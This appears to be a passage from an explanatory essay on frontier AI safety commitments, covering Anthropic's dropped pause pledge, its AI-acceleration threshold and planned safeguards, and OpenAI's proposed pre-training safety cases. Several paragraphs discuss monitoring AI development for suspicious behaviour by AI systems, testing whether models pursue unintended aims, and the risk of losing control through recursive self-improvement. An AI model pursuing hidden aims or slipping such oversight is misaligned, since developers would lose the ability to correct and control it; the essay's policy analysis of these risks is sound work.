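Anthropic also has strong reasons to keep going. In its share-sale filings, it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. It released two new models the day before the latest filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the first filing as committing the company to host outside evaluators, but not as committing it to slow down alone. He says Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the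 two-developer table, this amounts to assuming that the other developer will update until it agrees not to.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

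This replaced an absolute standard with one based partly on marginal risk. The change is reasonable if pausing would merely hand the lead to a more reckless company. But if two developers with roughly equal technology both followed this rule, neither would pause, because neither would have a significant lead. In the two-developer example, they would end up at 0.85 even if both would prefer to hold back together.

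The current policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two. Several conditions apply to the second route:

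- AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- Anthropic must compare the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it had seen before AI contributed much.
- Further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Doubling overall progress takes more than doubling each researcher's work, because capability also depends on training compute, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if that matters about as much as their labour, the labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. These assumptions are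 rough, but they suggest that AI would be transforming the daily work of research well before the company met its threshold.

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, didn't appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner observes that the last two statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

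METR thought the July models might already have crossed this threshold. It calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied progress at 1.97 times the baseline rate, just below the required factor of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

By relying on expectations, the company can act before the evidence is complete. This is sensible because an acceleration shows up in test scores only after it has begun, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the forecast, because the company doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

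Reaching the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that by that point the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. Zinner adds that it plans to record critical development work and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models pursue unintended aims. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic won't commit to following them alone.

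Protection against theft matters to the two-developer problem because a rival that steals a model has in effect adopted the update too, without the first developer's safeguards.

*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was also considering a policy change to preserve human control. Its position on autonomy comes close to Ball's proposed line between weak and strong recursion, and fits its warning in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. But having no plan to give Claude this autonomy is a weaker commitment than promising never to do so.

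None of these commitments limits how much an update may lower the chance of survival. An update could lower it from 0.95 to 0.94 without affecting the pace of research, and so without reaching the acceleration threshold. An improvement that doubled the pace could reach the threshold even if it made people safer.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 would require developers to make a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit with new laws in California and the European Union. The September proposal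 goes further because it would apply to the whole industry.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as "safe enough" if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. It applies this standard to deployment and to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning a model. A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release, because the model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from earlier models, the expected results of training, and the safeguards around the computers doing the training. If the model gains an unexpected ability during training, the original argument may no longer apply.

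A safety case can also draw on any kind of evidence relevant to an update. A developer might use a proof to show that the model can't reach the internet during training, trials to estimate how often it breaks instructions, and expert judgement to cover what remains. Reviewers can then challenge each part of the argument. This is an advantage over a single test score, though a well-organised argument can still rest on a false assumption.

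Like any absolute limit, a standard of acceptable safety can allow an update that breaks the no-decrease promise and block one that keeps it. If the limit is a 1% chance of extinction, a successor with a 2% chance fails, even if it would replace a version with a 5% chance. The rule then makes people safer only if it also stops the developer from using the old version.

| Commitment | Standard | When it can allow a fall in the survival probability |
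|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former pause pledge | Absolute: adequate safeguards | When the safeguards are adequate but the new version is still more dangerous than the old one |
| Anthropic's later position on pausing | Partly marginal: depends on its lead over competitors | When competitors are close enough that it would not pause |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Absolute: twice the baseline pace of progress | At any pace, since the threshold triggers safeguards and not a halt |
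| OpenAI's proposed safety cases | Argued acceptability | When the added risk is small enough for reviewers to accept |

Small acceptable risks can add up across companies as well as updates. If five developers each adopt ten updates, and each update adds a 0.1% chance of extinction, the total could approach 5%, even though every safety case might be sound on its own. To prevent this, someone would have to set a risk budget for the whole industry and decide how much of it each developer could use.

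Reviewers would also have to decide whether a safety case may mention competitors. If it may, every developer can argue that its model adds little to the danger from models that others are already training. But under a ban, reviewers might block an update that would protect people from a rival's more dangerous system. One compromise is to require two estimates, one that assumes rivals continue and one that assumes they hold back. If an update looks safe only when rivals continue, that is a reason to seek an agreement with them before approving it.

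Such an agreement wouldn't require either developer to give up its advantage alone, because each could commit to hold for as long as the other does. In the two-developer example, that would keep the survival probability at 0.95, provided each could check that the other wasn't secretly training a more capable model. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic called in June 2026 for AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. To turn that call into a commitment, Anthropic would have to state what the other companies must do, how it would check that they had done it, and how soon afterwards it would slow down itself.
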